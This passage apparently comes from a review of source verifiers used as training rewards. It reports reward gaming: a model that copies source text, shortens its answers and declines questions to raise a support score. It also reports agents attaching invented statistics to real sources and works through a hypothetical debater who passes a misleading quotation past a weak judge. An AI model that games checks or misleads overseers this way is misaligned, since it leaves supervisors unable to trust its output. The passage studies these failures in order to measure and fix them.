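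The result for the judge comes from one run with one judge. The two exact-check runs differ by 0.067, so a loss of a few hundredths could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the study explains why a judge can make many errors without spoiling training. It also suggests that developers could test for relational errors by measuring how often a verifier scores a reversed claim above a true paraphrase of the same source. A verifier that accepts both but scores the paraphrase higher may be safe as a reward even though it would be a poor filter.

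### Training on source support and on names

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, come closest to testing a source verifier as a reward. They trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck judged supported. The policy could raise this reward without becoming more accurate. In human labels on an existing dataset, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of those copied from the source. With *s*_a and *s*_c as the shares of authored and copied sentences that are supported, and ρ as the share that are copied:

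reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

At those rates, a model that switched from copying nothing to copying everything would raise its reward from 87.8% to 98.1%, although its own sentences would be no more reliable.

Qwen3.5-9B behaved in much the same way. The copied share of its text rose from 39% to 73%, its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected short answers they contained fell from 45% to 28%. Penalising copying made it decline 64.5% of the questions. The successful approach rewarded only supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added information beyond the question. Across four models and five datasets, this lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote more supported sentences than before.

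The models do not appear to have learned to state false relations. As measured by a separate judge, even the ordinary rewards usually lowered the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves. However, the judge might miss the same errors as the checker. Human annotators confirmed the improvement, but they compared only the original model with the one trained on the new reward.

One method rewards name matching directly. In *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained search agents on questions that came with a record of the entities on the path to the answer. A correct answer receives a reward of 1, while a wrong answer receives α times the share of those entities that the agent mentioned in its reasoning, scaled so that the highest share in the group of attempts counts as 1. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, this raised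 average accuracy on seven question sets from 61.4% to 64.2%. When they tested different values of α, accuracy peaked at 0.3 and fell on most benchmarks at 0.5.

Rewarding an agent for mentioning the right names can help, at least when a correct answer always earns more. But if every answer in a group is wrong, α cancels out of the advantage formula, and the agent gets full-strength reinforcement for mentioning those names, however it connects them. Zhao and colleagues see this as an advantage over ordinary GRPO, under which the agent learns nothing from such groups. The method rewards progress in a search and doesn't measure whether a source supports a claim, so its success doesn't show that name matching would be a safe test of support.

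Other research agents already train on judgements about evidence. *To Answer or to Abstain*, a 2026 paper on search agents, has a language model score whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. It penalises irrelevant citations so that the agent can't simply cite everything. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives extra reward to correct answers that satisfy a rubric covering citations. In Zhu, Wang and colleagues' *Dr.Credit* (2026), a judge gives credit for each rubric item that a search snippet supports. The matching is deliberately coarse because snippets are short, so a snippet that named the right companies but reported a different deal might earn credit.

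No published study appears to train a model against a verifier known to accept reversed or substituted relations and then count those errors in the model's output. The argument that such training would teach relational errors is based on the general mechanism and on what is known about other kinds of verifier error.

### What a partial audit can find

A developer watching the training reward might not notice that a model was exploiting the verifier. Suppose the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has risen by 20 points, but accepted answers that are correct have fallen from 54% of all answers to 48%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record alone can't reveal this, because the verdicts it contains are the same whether the accepted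 answers are right or wrong. Someone has to check some of the answers independently. In their experiment with a language model, a correction based on such checks reversed the fall in correctness.

Independent checks are expensive, so auditors often sample. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate what a clean sample is worth. If a document has *n* claims, *f* of them bad, and an auditor checks *b* at random, the chance of finding nothing wrong is

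P(pass) = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. With 2 bad claims among 10, an audit of 5 claims misses both 22% of the time. With 2 among 80, it misses both 88% of the time. If half of all documents are reliable, passing the audit raises the probability that the longer document is reliable from 50% to only 53%. To reach 80%, the auditor would have to check 40 of its 80 claims, compared with 5 of 10 for the short document.

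Relational errors are rare in the output of large models, which makes them hard to catch by checking only a few sentences. A model that states a wrong relation in 1% of its sentences would make about one such error in an 80-sentence report. An audit of five sentences from that report would usually miss the error, so the model could pass many such audits in a row.

Bańka and Chudziak assume that the auditor never misjudges a claim. If the auditor were an automatic verifier with the error rates from the filter example, and its errors were independent, half of the reliable documents would fail the five-claim audit. Passing would raise the probability that a document is reliable to only about 52%. If the verifier checked all 80 claims, it would wrongly flag about ten per document and still miss at least one of the two bad claims 64% of the time.

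### Citations in research agents' reports

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. Usually several models share the work. Searchers summarise pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, by Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), traces unsupported sentences in the final report to the step where the error arose. At each step, a language model checks whether the output follows from that step's input and keeps the necessary citations.

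| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors that began with the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

The first column counts only sentences that need a citation, and a sentence without one counts as unsupported. Many of the failures are therefore lost or incomplete citations rather than false claims. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were hallucinations, meaning the input didn't fully support the sentence. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model throughout, the share was 95%. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Such a citation would pass a check that the source exists and is on topic.

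The orchestrator's large share of errors is partly due to the method. The search for an error's source starts at the final report and stops at the first step with a mistake, so if the orchestrator made one, any earlier mistake behind the same sentence is missed. Tested separately, AI-Q's researcher made errors in 71% of its sentences, compared with 31% for the orchestrator. Text extracted from a single page was the most reliable, with an error rate under 4%.

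Hirsch and colleagues used this finding to improve AI-Q. Replacing the researchers' notes with extracts in the orchestrator's input raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. An instruction not to use uncited information had nearly the same effect. The standard errors are about 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

GPT-5-mini, which made all these judgements, is itself fallible. It matched the human labels exactly on 76% of 50 sentences. In Verma's test on court opinions, it caught only 44% of the wrong pages. If it is similarly lenient on web pages, the true shares of supported sentences are lower than those in the table. The error types also don't distinguish wrong relations from other unsupported statements, so the study shows where bad citations arise but not how many have the right names in the wrong relation.

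### Quotations in debate

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them. In some experiments only the debaters can read the source, and a program marks each quotation as verified if its exact words appear there. This check would catch the invented *Zubulake* quotation.

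But the program confirms only that the words occur in the source. A debater could claim that Halden Energy closed its Oslo office and quote the article: "After the sale it closed its Oslo office." The program would mark the quotation as verified because the article contains it. In the article, "it" refers to Brandt Capital, the subject of the previous sentence, but the judge can't see that.

Debate has an advantage over a simple filter because the other debater can quote that previous sentence. The correction depends on the opponent noticing the problem and the judge working out what "it" means, so the relation still needs checking after the program has approved both quotations. This limitation follows from how string matching works. The experiments on citations and training rewards don't measure how often the limitation would mislead a judge.
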